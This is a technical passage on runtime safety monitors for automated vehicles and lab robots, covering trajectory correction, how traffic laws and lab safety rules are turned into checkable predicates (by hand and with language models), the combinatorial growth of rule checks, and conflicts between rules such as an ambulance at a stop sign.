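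A monitor can also warn a person or the system itself. Wang and colleagues compared warning with stopping on simulated household robots controlled by a language model. In the warning version, the monitor adds a message to the instructions for the model, for example that the robot is about to leave the kitchen with the stove on, and the model then selects the next action. The warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65%, and the robots completed 80% as many tasks as they did without a monitor. The strictest version, which halts the robot, reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the robots completed fewer tasks than with warnings.

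Other monitors change the command, as in the earlier example of limiting a car's acceleration to a permitted range. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) applies this idea to adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set speed. Its automaton has five control modes and a trap state for a safety failure, and the monitor edits outgoing commands so that they always satisfy the safety rule. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) uses a less strict criterion for automated valet parking. The monitor estimates the probability of avoiding a collision if the car carries out the next command and, to avoid unnecessary interventions, overrides the command only if this probability is below a threshold.

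Stopping the car is the simplest response to a violation, but it doesn't suit every rule. If the car breaks a rule by failing to move off at a green light, applying the emergency brake makes the violation worse.

### REDriver and the corrected trajectory

*REDriver* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) is an early example of a less drastic correction. It works with Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. Apollo's planning module produces a trajectory, a list of the positions and speeds the car should have over the next few seconds. REDriver intercepts this list before it reaches the module that operates the steering and brakes. It combines the trajectory with Apollo's predictions for other road users and traffic lights and calculates the robustness of the result, so the verdict is about the near future.

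In one of their examples, the car is 44 metres from a stop line and the light is about to turn red. The plan puts the car 8.15 metres before the line after 6 seconds and 0.75 metres past it after 8 seconds, when the light is red. REDriver then takes these steps:

1. It finds the first moment at which the robustness falls below a warning threshold, here 10. This happens at 6 seconds, where the robustness is 6.15 (the 8.15 metres less a 2-metre limit in the rule).
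2. It calculates how strongly each quantity affects the robustness at that moment. The distances to the stop line and to the junction have by far the largest influence, 0.5 each.
3. It divides the missing 3.85 by 0.5 and moves the car's planned position back by the result, 7.7 metres. Both distances increase together, so the robustness rises to 13.85.

The minimum and maximum functions are hard to differentiate, so the second step uses smooth functions that approximate them. The correction changes only the position at 6 seconds, so the plan would still put the car past the line at 8 seconds, and the car would have to speed up to get there. The method treats the planner as a black box and ignores such connections between quantities. It depends on Apollo continually producing new plans, and REDriver checks each one.

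Sun and colleagues tested this in a simulator on three junctions where Apollo was known to break the Chinese traffic-light rules. They ran each setting 100 times. The table gives the number of runs without a violation.

| Warning threshold | Double-lined junction | Single-direction junction | T-junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo alone | 40 | 18 | 45 |
| 0.0 | 73 | 26 | 41 |
| 0.2 | 85 | 85 | 46 |
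| 0.6 | 98 | 91 | 55 |
| 0.9 | 99 | 96 | 42 |
| 1.0 | 80 | 35 | 43 |
| 1.2 | 81 | 24 | 39 |

With a threshold of 0, REDriver acts only on plans that already break the rule, which is sometimes too late. With a threshold of 1 or more, it corrects plans that were fine. At the single-direction junction, the share of plans it changed rose from 3.6% at a threshold of 0.9 to 42.6% at 1.0.

Sun and colleagues attribute the jump to the many valid plans that have a robustness of 1. These values may result from how they code colours as numbers. In their example, green is 1 and red is 2, so a green light has a margin of 1 from being red. A car that drives correctly through a green light could then count as close to a violation. If so, the best threshold depends partly on an arbitrary choice of numbers.

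At the T-junction, REDriver made little difference at any threshold. Traffic was heavy there, and Apollo sometimes issued a stop command, which takes priority over the planned trajectory. The checks took under 12 milliseconds even in the slowest case. Like the SceneFlow study, the experiment assumes accurate data about the surroundings.

### How early a warning has to come

A correction helps only while the car can still avoid the violation. *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Xing and colleagues, 2024) defines the time-to-violation as the first moment when the planned trajectory breaks the rule, and the time-to-comply as the last moment before that when the car can still switch to a trajectory that obeys the rule. If no such moment exists, correcting the trajectory cannot prevent the violation.

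For a car heading for a stop line, the interval between the two can be estimated from its speed v and a constant braking rate a. The car needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, which it would cover in v/(2a) seconds at constant speed. At 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second), this is about 1.2 seconds with firm braking at 6 m/s² on a dry road, and 4.6 seconds with braking at 1.5 m/s² on ice. The monitor's reaction time adds to this. If it runs twice a second, up to half a second can pass before it detects a change, and Lin and colleagues' method takes 0.11 seconds on average to calculate a correction. The monitor therefore has to predict the violation roughly 1.8 seconds ahead on a dry road, and a fixed warning time chosen for those conditions would be too short on ice.

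Wang and colleagues try to gain time by predicting further ahead than the current plan. Their program records 30 runs of a traffic scenario and describes each moment with a few predicates, such as the colour of the light and whether the car has stopped. It then counts how often each combination of predicate values is followed by each of the others. It uses these frequencies to calculate the probability that the rest of the drive will be free of violations, and issues a warning if that probability falls below a threshold.

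They compared their warning times with REDriver's in seven scenarios. In one that ended in a collision, their warning came 12.6 to 38.7 seconds in advance, depending on the threshold, and REDriver's came 0.6 to 1.7 seconds in advance. But at the threshold for which they report no false alarms, three of the seven warnings came less than a second before the violation, one of them only a hundredth of a second before.

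The longest warnings also call for some caution. All seven scenarios came from a collection of known violations, and a model trained on runs that mostly end badly can predict a bad end early without detecting anything specific that the car is doing wrong. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that thirty runs are far too few for a statistical guarantee. Finally, at 50 km/h, a car 38.7 seconds from a collision is still more than 500 metres away from it, and it is hard to say what the car should do differently at that distance.

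Lin and colleagues instead correct the plan as late as possible. They keep the original trajectory up to the time-to-comply and replace only what comes after it. In tests on 150 scenarios from recorded traffic, this succeeded in 98.9% of cases for a stop-line rule but only 75.0% for a rule about giving way at junctions. Two methods that replan the whole trajectory succeeded in about a third of the give-way cases. Some failures of the correction method were unavoidable because the recording started when no lawful trajectory was left. Others arose because the method describes the area where two vehicles' paths cross only roughly. Lin and colleagues also tried the method on a real vehicle, and conclude that a car still needs a separate fail-safe manoeuvre for when the correction fails.

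## Writing predicates from human rules, by hand and with language models

Lin and colleagues could correct a trajectory to satisfy the stop-line rule because somebody had already turned that rule into a formula over positions and times. Most traffic rules, and most safety rules for robots, exist only as sentences written for people. Predicate engineering means choosing, defining, tuning and maintaining the predicates that connect these sentences to a scene description.

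### One rule from the statute to the monitor

To turn the Virginia rule against following too closely into a check, an engineer first marks every expression a program must evaluate. These are "follow", "another vehicle, trailer, or semitrailer", "more closely than is reasonable and prudent", and the three things the driver must consider: the speed of both vehicles, the traffic, and the condition of the highway.

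The next step is to settle what these expressions mean in law, ideally with a lawyer who knows how courts have read them. The wording alone leaves several questions open:

- Is a car in a queue at a red light following the car in front of it?
- How long does ego have to stay close to the van before it is following it?
- If the van cuts in and leaves a short gap, from what moment is ego at fault?
- May the gap be shorter in dense traffic, or should it be longer?

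The engineer then chooses predicates. In the version that Woodlief and colleagues tested, a vehicle breaks the rule if four conditions hold together for a set time: it is too close to another vehicle, it is in the same lane, it is behind that vehicle, and the vehicle in front is not stationary. The last condition exempts cars queuing at a red light, but also a car that rolls up to within half a metre of a parked van. In a jam moving at walking pace, however, the vehicles in front are not stationary, so every driver who is "too close" breaks the rule.

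Their formula starts the clock when the four conditions change from not all true to all true. This works for the cut-in, because ego gets the full allowed time to drop back. But if the van is already too close when it first enters the scene description, perhaps because perception was slow to detect it, the clock never starts.

The predicates still need definitions over measurable quantities. Woodlief and colleagues leave "too close" to the program that generates the scene graph, and mention that it could use a range of distances, the vehicles' speeds or the road conditions. The 10 metres in Toledo and colleagues' monitor are the simplest choice. A definition that depends on speed needs an assumption about how suddenly the van could stop. Suppose both vehicles travel at speed v, ego reacts after t seconds and then brakes at rate a, and the van brakes at rate b, which is at least as hard. Ego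 then needs a gap of at least

vt + v²/(2a) − v²/(2b).

Here vt is the distance ego covers before it reacts, v²/(2a) is its braking distance, and v²/(2b) is the van's. The table gives the minimum gap when ego reacts after 1 second and brakes at 6 m/s².

| Definition of "too close" | 30 km/h | 50 km/h | 110 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed distance | 10 m | 10 m | 10 m |
| The van can brake as hard as ego | 8 m | 14 m | 31 m |
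| The van can brake harder (8 m/s²) | 10 m | 18 m | 50 m |
| The van can stop dead | 14 m | 30 m | 108 m |

If the van is 15 metres ahead at 50 km/h, ego breaks the rule if the van can brake harder than ego, and otherwise obeys it. All four definitions are defensible readings of "reasonable and prudent", at least at city speeds.

The choice also determines which data the monitor needs. Suppose the road is icy and both vehicles can brake at only 1.5 m/s². If the monitor assumes equal braking, the required gap at 50 km/h is still 14 metres, because the two braking distances cancel out. The monitor then does not need data on the road surface, although the statute mentions the condition of the highway. If the van could stop instantly, for example by hitting something, the gap would have to be 78 metres, and the monitor would need a good estimate of how slippery the road is. None of the four definitions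 accounts for "the traffic".

The engineer also has to set a duration, such as the 2.5 seconds or the half-second that Woodlief and colleagues tried. They tested their definitions on three recordings that CARLA's developers provide as examples of particular situations, such as overtaking two bicycles or meeting an ambulance at a junction. They expected no violations in these recordings, but the monitor reported ten:

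- Three came from the half-second limit on following and two from the 7-metre distance to bicycles, which are both deliberately strict.
- Three came from the vehicles, described earlier, that had stopped short of the stop line.
- One was the ambulance, which did not wait its turn at the junction.
- One was a car that met oncoming traffic before it had finished overtaking. Here the verdict depends on how much clear road the rule demands.

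The engineer has to revisit a different step for each of these kinds of results. The half-second limit needs a new threshold, and the stop line case needs a new definition of "at the junction". For the ambulance case, the engineer has to reread the law, because a different section gives emergency vehicles priority. The next section covers such conflicts between rules.

### How much of the Virginia code fits

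Woodlief and colleagues also went through all 207 sections of the Virginia code's chapter on traffic regulation and sorted them by what a monitor would need.

| Type of section | Number |
|---|---|
| Does not apply to automated vehicles | 93 |
| Fully expressible with predicates about a single scene | 87 |
| Partly expressible that way, but also needs to follow particular entities over time | 8 |
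| Expressible only by following particular entities over time | 15 |
| Too vague to encode | 4 |

The sections that do not apply include administrative provisions and rules about human limits, such as a ban on driving for more than 13 hours in any 24. Of the 114 that do apply, 23 need SceneFlow's symbolic entities, because they concern what a particular vehicle does over several scenes. Though few, these sections are important, because they include five of the 12 in the article on right of way.

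With symbolic entities, 110 of the 114 sections count as expressible, meaning that the language has the operators they need, provided that the scene graph supplies the right facts. It doesn't mean that 110 working rules exist. The study presents and tests eight of the 23 sections that need tracking.

The boundary between vague and expressible is also less clear than the table suggests. One of the four excluded sections forbids reckless driving, which includes driving "so as to endanger the life, limb, or property of any person". The tailgating section counts as expressible, although its phrase "reasonable and prudent" is hardly more precise. An engineer can replace that phrase with a distance and cover most cases, whereas recklessness would need a list of all the dangerous ways to drive. The figure of 110 therefore depends partly on which simplifications the researchers accepted.

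Such simplifications can hide most of a rule. Sun and colleagues encoded Chinese traffic laws for their correction tool, and Woodlief and colleagues point out that this encoding uses a true-or-false variable for whether another vehicle has priority at a junction. The encoding assumes that another program supplies the value. The formula is complete, but somebody still has to write the program that decides who has priority, which is the difficult part of a right-of-way rule.

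### Definitions at their edges

Even when the law gives a number, a predicate's definition can fail to match it. Virginia requires drivers to leave at least 3 feet (0.91 metres) when passing a bicycle, and Woodlief and colleagues represented this as 2 metres between centres. For a car 1.8 metres wide and a bicycle 0.6 metres wide, this leaves a gap of 0.8 metres, slightly less than the law requires. For a lorry 2.5 metres wide, it leaves 0.45 metres, about half the legal distance.

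The length of the car causes a different error. If a car is 4.5 metres long and the bicycle is level with its front bumper, their centres are at least 2.25 metres apart even if the vehicles touch. The monitor would report nothing until the car had moved further forward. Measuring the gap between the two outlines would solve both problems, but the perception system would then have to estimate each vehicle's size and heading as well as its position. The law also requires drivers to pass at a reasonable speed, but the published formula has no predicate for speed.

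The stop-line cases are harder to repair because a change that corrects them can create errors in other cases. An engineer could extend the junction area back by 5 metres, so that a vehicle that stops short of the line keeps its place in the order of arrival. But a car still rolling towards the line would then count as having arrived, and could be placed ahead of a car that has already stopped on another road. Requiring the vehicle to be stationary would prevent that, but a car that stops second in a queue, 5 metres back, might then claim a turn before it reaches the line.

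### Two versions of a vague word

Lukas Westhofen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center developed a more systematic way to deal with vague terms, working with a carmaker, a law firm and a software company on the German rules for motorway driving. They report on the project in *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (edited by Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer, 2022).

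Their method has two layers. The lower layer is an ontology of basic terms, such as "vehicle" and "in front of", which the team assumed a car's perception software could recognise. The upper layer uses these terms to define the predicates that appear in the traffic rules. The lawyers explained each legal term through simpler ones until the team reached terms it considered observable. For instance, a "large enough" distance depends on the stopping distance, which depends on speed, reaction time and braking distance. Braking distance in turn depends on tyres, road surface, weather and temperature, and at that point the team settled for a partial definition.

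The German distance rule requires a gap that is "generally" large enough to stop behind the vehicle in front, even if that vehicle brakes suddenly. "Generally" allows for exceptions, and nobody can list them all. Westhofen and colleagues therefore wrote two versions of the condition. To establish that drivers obey the rule, the monitor applies it to all vehicles except those in a convoy. To establish that somebody breaks it, the monitor applies it only to vehicles that are outside a convoy and travel faster than 10 metres per second (36 km/h). This leaves out cars that are just moving off after waiting in traffic. Together, the two versions give the following results:

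| Situation | Certainly obeys the rule | Certainly breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gap large enough | yes | no |
| Gap too short, 30 m/s, no convoy | no | yes |
| Gap too short, 8 m/s, no convoy | no | no |
| Gap too short, in a convoy | yes | no |

In the third situation the monitor gives no verdict, and a person has to judge the case. This differs from the verdict "not yet decided" for an unfinished drive, because waiting for more scenes doesn't help. With only one version, the team would have had to accept either false alarms whenever traffic moves off or missed violations at low speed.

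Westhofen and colleagues identified over 160 relevant rules and formalised 111 of them. Most of the rest only define terms. The 111 rules needed more than 600 terms, half of them basic terms and half predicates. The team could not fully define nearly 60 of the predicates, roughly a fifth, and about half of those were vague legal concepts. Because rules share predicates, these gaps left only 62% of the 111 rules complete. The team built simulated test scenarios for 26 rules, each with a case that satisfies the rule and a case that violates it.

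Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich has pursued a separate line of work. According to Westhofen and colleagues, it began with monitors in linear temporal logic and moved on to metric temporal logic, which adds time limits to the operators. The group formalised rules for interstate driving in 2020 and for intersections in 2022. Althoff and his colleagues also verified their calculation of a safe distance with a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Such a proof rules out errors in the derivation and the code, but it doesn't show that a court would accept the assumed reaction time.

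### Court rulings and recorded drivers

In *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) formalized rules for German dual carriageways. They split each rule into a premise (when it applies) and a conclusion (what the driver must do), and included any exceptions in the premise. Where the wording was vague, they looked for court rulings.

German law allows overtaking only on the left but does not define overtaking. In 1968, the Federal Court of Justice ruled that passing a vehicle counts as overtaking even without a lane change. The formal rule therefore prohibits passing on the right, even by a car that stays in the right-hand lane throughout. The law also requires the overtaking vehicle to be "substantially" faster. A 2009 ruling set this difference at 10 km/h for trucks, and Esterle and colleagues used the same value for cars because they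 found no other.

For other terms, the researchers had to choose values themselves. For example, drivers may pass on the right in dense traffic, which the researchers defined as at least eight other vehicles within 20 metres. On a carriageway with two lanes, nine vehicles would then share about 80 metres of lane, or about 9 metres each, including the vehicle's own length. Traffic that tightly packed has almost stopped, and a German driver might call traffic "dense" much earlier. The word "near" means 5 metres in the rule for merging lanes but 3 metres in the rule for a vehicle being overtaken.

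The researchers then checked six rules on recordings of human drivers at merging points in Germany and China. This helped them find errors in their predicates, which they corrected before measuring how often drivers broke the rules:

- Drivers kept less than the safe distance to the vehicle in front about 8% of the time in Germany and 4% in China.
- About one lane change in four left an unsafe distance to the vehicle behind, at both sites.
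- About 1% of vehicles in Germany and more than 2% in China broke the rule that vehicles from two merging lanes take turns.

All these figures measure behaviour against German law, which does not bind drivers in China. They also come from a dataset that focuses on dense interactions, so they don't describe ordinary driving.

A high violation rate can mean that drivers behave badly or that the definition is too strict. For lane changes, the law forbids endangering the traffic behind, and the formal rule expresses this as a full safe distance to the new follower. If a quarter of lane changes really endangered somebody, we would expect many more collisions and emergency stops. More likely, drivers accept short gaps for a few seconds because they expect the driver behind to adjust. An automated car that strictly followed the formal rule would have to refuse many of the gaps that people use to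 merge.

The safe-distance figure depends heavily on the assumed reaction time. Esterle and colleagues found many more violations than an earlier study by Althoff's group, which they attribute to including a reaction time of 1 second. In the formula for the van, if both vehicles brake equally hard, the required gap at 50 km/h is 14 metres with a reaction time of 1 second and zero with no reaction time.

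Esterle and colleagues suggest that a violation rate near 100% would probably mean the formalisation contains an error. Rates near zero are less informative, because a predicate that is never true also produces no violations. Telling good definitions from bad ones requires someone to look at individual cases and decide whether the driver did anything wrong. The researchers leave this check for false alarms and missed violations to future work, along with a review of their legal analysis by lawyers.

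### What is known about the cost

Engineers often say that predicate engineering takes a lot of work, but none of these three driving projects reports how many hours it took. In the same workshop volume, Ha-Thanh Nguyen and colleagues write that lawyers need a "huge amount of time" to understand logical notation and write formulas in it, but they give no figure. Their paper proposes a simpler notation, so they have a reason to stress the problem.

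Published counts give a rough idea of the work involved. Westhofen and colleagues needed more than five terms per rule, and their project involved lawyers, engineers and logicians. Esterle and colleagues list 19 predicates for six rules. But a predicate such as "in front of" appears in many rules and needs only one definition, so the work per rule probably falls as the vocabulary grows. Formulas can also share a structure. Woodlief and colleagues wrote three of their right-of-way rules with one template, in which one vehicle must hold its position until another has given up its priority.

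There is less evidence about adapting a set of rules to another country. Carmakers have to do this because a UN regulation on automated lane keeping requires the system to comply with the traffic rules of the country where it operates. Esterle and colleagues changed one value between their German and Chinese sites, reducing the distance at which a vehicle counts as near the end of its lane from 55 to 20 metres. This adapted the predicate to a different road layout but kept German law. Adapting the rules to another country's law would require a new legal analysis, though the geometric predicates could probably stay the same.

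The evidence for high cost is therefore the number of terms, the range of professions involved and the experience of people who have done the work. This is enough to believe that the first hundred rules are expensive, but not to estimate how expensive they are or to compare their cost with that of building the perception software that supplies the facts.

### Laboratory rules for a language model

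Language models might save much of this effort by translating the rules automatically. In *LabGuard*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026) tried this for robots in chemistry laboratories, where safety rules come from manuals, chemical databases and written procedures.

Their system translates each rule into a fixed form with six fields. For the instruction not to mix hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite (household bleach), the fields contain:

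- the type of constraint: chemical incompatibility
- the substances: hydrochloric acid and sodium hypochlorite
- the actions to watch: pour, transfer and mix
- the predicate: the destination container must not already hold an incompatible substance
- the severity: high
- the response: block the action

A second program uses the type to select a check from a library that the researchers wrote by hand, and fills in the substances and limits. If the robot is about to pour acid into a beaker of bleach, the monitor looks up what the beaker contains and blocks the action. The language model never writes code for the monitor and does not run while the robot works. This limits its mistakes to the six fields, but it also means the system can only enforce rules that somebody has already programmed a check for.

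To train and test the translation, Yang and colleagues collected 203 rules and expanded them with paraphrases into 812 examples. Five annotators with a background in chemistry or robotics each reviewed every example, and they decided by majority vote. That amounts to about 4,000 reviews, so the automatic translation still took considerable manual work.

The main test used rules from a type of source left out of training, such as chemical databases. The best version combined a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B with fixed rules for recognising substances. It reached an F1 score of 79.4 out of 100 for the actions to watch, but reproduced the exact predicate in only 23.1% of cases, compared with 15.8% for a simple program that searches for text patterns.

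The scoring may account for part of this low figure. Yang and colleagues note that even their more lenient score, which compares predicates piece by piece, can treat "temp > 80" and "80 < temp" as different although they mean the same thing. They don't report how many mismatches were of this kind. The lenient score is 36.7 in one of the paper's tables and 20.4 in another, for what appears to be the same test.

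They then ran the resulting monitors on 100 simulated scenarios, 70 dangerous and 30 safe. For comparison, they built monitors from the annotators' labels.

| Source of the monitors | Dangerous scenarios caught (of 70) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Text patterns | 34 | 9 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 41 | 7 |
| Human labels | 54 | 4 |

The language model's monitors missed 29 dangerous scenarios. For 16 of these, the hand-written library had no suitable check, such as one for reactions that give off heat, so even perfect translation would have missed them. The other 13 misses were due to translation. Extending the library would therefore have prevented more misses than perfecting the language model's translation.

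The quality of the predicates also had surprisingly little effect on how many dangerous scenarios the system caught. The lenient predicate score was 87.5 when the test rules came from the same sources as the training rules and 20.4 when they came from unfamiliar sources, but the share of dangerous scenarios caught fell only from 58.6% to 58.2%. Yang and colleagues explain that once the system knows which actions a rule applies to, it can rely mostly on the ready-made checks for the rest. This is encouraging for simple rules such as "never mix these two". A wrong predicate would probably matter more when the predicate holds the content of the rule, as with a temperature limit that depends on the volume of liquid.

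The paper also reports that unsafe events occurred in 23.8% of episodes with monitors from the finished system, down from 39.5% with monitors from the same language model before training. Both figures come from tests with a monitor, so they don't show how much safer a robot becomes with a monitor than without one. All the tests ran in simulation, where the monitor has information about what is in each container. A real robot would have to get that information from labels, records or sensors.

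### Instructions to a moving robot

*From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025) studies instructions that a user gives a robot on the spot, such as "be quiet around the patient's bed". GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, receives the instruction with a description of the robot and some examples. It fills in a template with five fields: the type of constraint, the object, the distance to keep, and the maximum speeds for driving and turning. Perception software then locates the object, and a separate program adjusts the robot's movements to satisfy the constraint.

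Some instructions contain the numbers that the template needs, such as "maintain 0.25 m margin from cars". For "be extra careful near stairs", the model has to choose the numbers itself, including the distance that counts as near and the speed that counts as careful. Woodlief and colleagues made the same kind of choice for "too close", but the model makes it in seconds and without recorded data to test it on. The template also limits which instructions can be expressed. It has no field for noise, so "be quiet" has to become a limit on speed or distance, which a slow robot with a loud fan could satisfy while still waking the patient.

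Feng and colleagues gave GPT-4o each of 12 instructions five times. It produced a correct constraint in 52 of the 60 attempts and asked the user for clarification in the other eight, so by this count it never produced an incorrect constraint. The paper doesn't state who judged the constraints or by what standard. The sample is also small, since five attempts at the same instruction are not independent tests. Even if the 12 instructions were a random sample of what users say and the model handled them all perfectly, its error rate on new instructions could be as high as 22% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval).

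In simulation, the robot then had to reach a goal within 35 seconds while respecting the constraint. It succeeded in 92% of trials with instructions such as "avoid going beneath the table", but in only 60% of trials with vague ones. In the other 40%, it did not violate the constraint but ran out of time, either because perception marked too large an area as forbidden or because the safety program kept overriding the planned route. The simulated sensors had no noise. In a cluttered office, a real robot obeyed the one instruction it was tested on, "Don't go under the standing desk".

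### Who checks the translation

LabGuard automatically checks the form of each translation. It rejects an output if a field is missing, a substance is unknown or no check exists for it. But an output can pass if the model names the wrong substance from the list or writes "below 80 degrees" where the manual has "above". Five annotators checked the training and testing examples, but nobody is assigned to check the new rules a laboratory adds later. In the navigation system, the user can correct the robot when the model asks a question, but the model does not ask if it misunderstands an instruction without detecting any ambiguity.

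Newer language models would probably make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o or a small model such as Qwen3-8B. But people are less likely to look for mistakes when they are rarer, and a wrong safety rule may do no visible harm until the situation it was written for occurs.

Translation by hand has the same weakness, which Westhofen and colleagues call the congruence problem. A monitor should judge a situation lawful exactly when a legal expert would, but they consider a perfect match unachievable for traffic rules. They aim instead for a monitor that finds a situation lawful only when a legal expert would agree. The meaning of a rule can change at every handover between the lawyer, the requirements engineer, the programmer and the tester. In one of their examples, a lawyer counts trams and trains as vehicles, but an engineer trains the perception software only on vehicles with road wheels, so the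 car gets too close to a tram even though the formula for keeping a distance is correct.

A program can easily find some errors. For example, every case that certainly breaks the German distance rule must also be one to which the rule could apply. If an engineer forgets to exclude convoys from the version for violations, a program can detect the contradiction between the two versions. The same kind of check would work on rules from a language model if the model writes both versions.

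A person still has to judge whether a consistent rule matches the law. Westhofen and colleagues point out that a legal expert can't review every test run, so the choice of cases matters. Most lawyers can't read a formula in temporal logic, but they can look at a picture of a car that has stopped 3 metres short of the line and decide whether it has arrived. The most useful pictures show cases just on either side of a threshold, or cases that two plausible definitions would classify differently, such as the van 15 metres ahead at 50 km/h. A program can search recorded drives for such cases, and a language model could suggest the alternative definitions.

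## How objects, predicates and rules multiply and conflict

People can improve definitions one at a time by looking at pictures of borderline cases. But a monitor applies all its rules together to everything in the scene, and there are soon too many combinations for anyone to look at.

### Three kinds of growth

The number of rule instantiations the monitor has to check grows with the number of objects. A rule about two objects applies to ordered pairs, because "the van is too close to ego" and "ego is too close to the van" are different claims. With thirty objects, a two-object rule has 30 × 29 = 870 instantiations, and a three-object rule has 30 × 29 × 28 = 24,360.

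The number of predicates determines how many situations can occur. Twenty predicates that can each be true or false allow 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. Some are impossible, such as a car that is both stationary and speeding, but far too many remain to review one by one.

More rules make more conflicts possible. Fifty rules form 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs, and the two rules in any pair might require incompatible things in some situation. The 110 expressible sections of the Virginia code would form 5,995 pairs. Some conflicts appear only when three rules apply together, and 50 rules form 19,600 groups of three.

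| What multiplies | Starting number | Count | Count if the starting number doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered pairs of objects | 30 objects | 870 | 3,540 |
| Ordered triples of objects | 30 objects | 24,360 | 205,320 |
| Combinations of predicate values | 20 predicates | 1,048,576 | about 1.1 trillion |
| Pairs of rules | 50 rules | 1,225 | 4,950 |

A faster computer or a better algorithm can handle many more instantiations. More situations and more conflicts between rules mostly require more human judgement, because somebody has to decide what should happen in each situation and which rule should give way in each conflict.

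### Automaton copies over time

The number of instantiations also grows over time, because SceneFlow starts new copies of a rule's automaton in every scene. With three symbolic entities (variables that stay bound to one object) and 30 objects, it could start 24,360 copies per scene, or almost 3 million a minute at two scenes a second. Most would finish at once, but a copy that tracks a car waiting at a stop sign has to stay active until the car moves. The number of objects also grows during a drive, because SceneFlow never removes an entity from the graph. In the study, the recording with the most entities had 813.

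Woodlief and colleagues estimate that checking one rule with three symbolic entities over 33 recordings, 44,455 scenes in total, would require on the order of 10²⁸⁰⁰⁰ copies of the monitor without optimisation. Their optimised version used about 10⁸, or roughly 2,200 per scene.

The first figure looks like a large overestimate. The researchers' formula multiplies together the numbers of possible bindings in all the scenes, but copies that start in different scenes should be added. With about 400 entities per scene and 3,583 scenes, the length of the longest recording, the formula gives 400 to the power of 3 × 3,583, or about 10²⁸⁰⁰⁰. In the researchers' example with one symbolic entity, two vehicles and two scenes, each scene starts one copy for each vehicle and one with the symbolic entity left undefined. That makes six copies in total, while the formula gives nine.

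A more realistic upper limit lets each symbolic entity stand for any of 813 entities, or none, from any of 3,583 scenes. This gives about 2.9 million choices for each symbolic entity and 2.5 × 10¹⁹ combinations for all three. Even if all 33 recordings were this large, the total would be below 10²¹. No computer in a car could run that many copies, so the monitor still needs the optimisations.

For example, the rule about leaving a junction in the correct lane has three symbolic entities: a vehicle, the lane it comes from and the lane it leaves by. A scene might contain 12 vehicles, 8 lanes and 10 other things.

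1. **Typed variables.** SceneFlow lets two symbolic entities stand for the same object, so without types there are 30³ = 27,000 possible bindings. If the monitor considers only vehicles for the first symbolic entity and only lanes for the other two, 12 × 8 × 8 = 768 remain. The monitor can also require an object to be visible at the moment of binding, which excludes everything that ego left behind long ago.
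2. **Late binding.** The monitor starts with one copy in which nothing is bound, and binds a symbolic entity only when the automaton's next state depends on it. In the first scene, the rule depends only on which vehicle is in which lane, so the monitor needs 12 × 8 = 96 copies. If each vehicle is in one lane, 12 of these stay active. Suppose two of the vehicles enter the junction in the next scene. The lane they leave by now matters, and the monitor creates 2 × 8 = 16 more copies. The total is about 112 instead of 768.
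3. **Shared queries.** The eight copies for one vehicle differ only in the exit lane, and all of them need to know whether the vehicle is still in the junction. The monitor runs this query once and uses the result in all eight. The number of copies stays the same, but each one takes less work.

Engineers can reduce the number of instantiations further by checking only ego's behaviour, as in the timing tests described earlier. If ego takes one of the two places in a rule about pairs, 29 of the 870 instantiations remain.

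All these optimisations make the monitor faster without changing its verdicts. If the rules are wrong for a situation that nobody considered, the optimised monitor still reaches the wrong verdict.

### The ambulance at the stop sign

Two rules can conflict, as they do in one of the recordings that Woodlief and colleagues tested. Ego arrives first at a junction with stop signs, but an ambulance runs its stop sign and goes ahead while ego waits. The monitor reported that the ambulance violated the first-come rule, which requires vehicles at stop signs to go in order of arrival. It did not report ego for violating the emergency rule, which requires a vehicle to wait for an emergency vehicle that has its lights on.

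The report has some practical value because, even if ego's perception doesn't recognise the ambulance, the monitor detects that another vehicle is taking ego's turn, and ego can stay where it is. But the report is wrong as a judgement of the ambulance. The obvious fix is to add an exception to the first-come rule so that a second vehicle with emergency lights on does not have to wait.

This repair exposes a gap in the emergency rule. As published, its formula applies to a vehicle only if the emergency vehicle is already at the junction when that vehicle arrives, or arrives in the same scene. Ego arrived before the ambulance, so the rule never applied to it. Ego still would not have violated the rule if it had pulled out in front of the ambulance.

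An engineer could therefore make the emergency rule apply from the first scene in which both vehicles are at the junction, whichever arrived first. The new version would also have to exempt a car that is already halfway across. Even then, if an ambulance and a fire engine meet there, each has to wait for the other. The engineer could add a second exception so that emergency vehicles don't have to wait for each other, but then neither of them has to wait under either rule.

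The table shows who has to wait after each change.

| Arrives first, then second | Published rules | First exception added | Emergency rule extended | Second exception added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, car | second car | second car | second car | second car |
| Car, ambulance | ambulance | nobody | car | car |
| Ambulance, car | car | car | car | car |
| Ambulance, fire engine | fire engine | fire engine | each waits for the other | nobody |

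Each change was reasonable on its own. But two emergency vehicles may well be driving to the same fire, and under the final rules they could collide at the junction without breaking either rule.

Counting rule pairs also underestimates the number of possible conflicts. The case in which each waits for the other involves only the emergency rule, applied twice with the roles exchanged, so an engineer who compared all 1,225 pairs of different rules would not find it.

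### Exceptions inside each rule

Writing exceptions into the rules, as in this example, needs no new software, and the verdicts remain easy to explain. But the engineer has to find every rule that an exception affects. Virginia also requires a driver to yield to a vehicle on the right if both arrive at about the same time, so the ambulance needs an exception to that rule too. Each change can alter the effect of earlier ones, and ten exceptions that can apply independently allow 1,024 combinations. This method may be manageable for a short list of motorway rules, but it is a poor fit for open-ended legal terms such as the German "generally".

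### Ranking the rules

A rulebook ranks rules by importance without changing them. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe this method, developed for self-driving cars at the company nuTonomy, in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. Each rule r assigns a number r(x) to a possible course of events x. The number is 0 if x fully complies with the rule and increases with the severity of the violation. For a speed limit, it could be the time spent above the limit.

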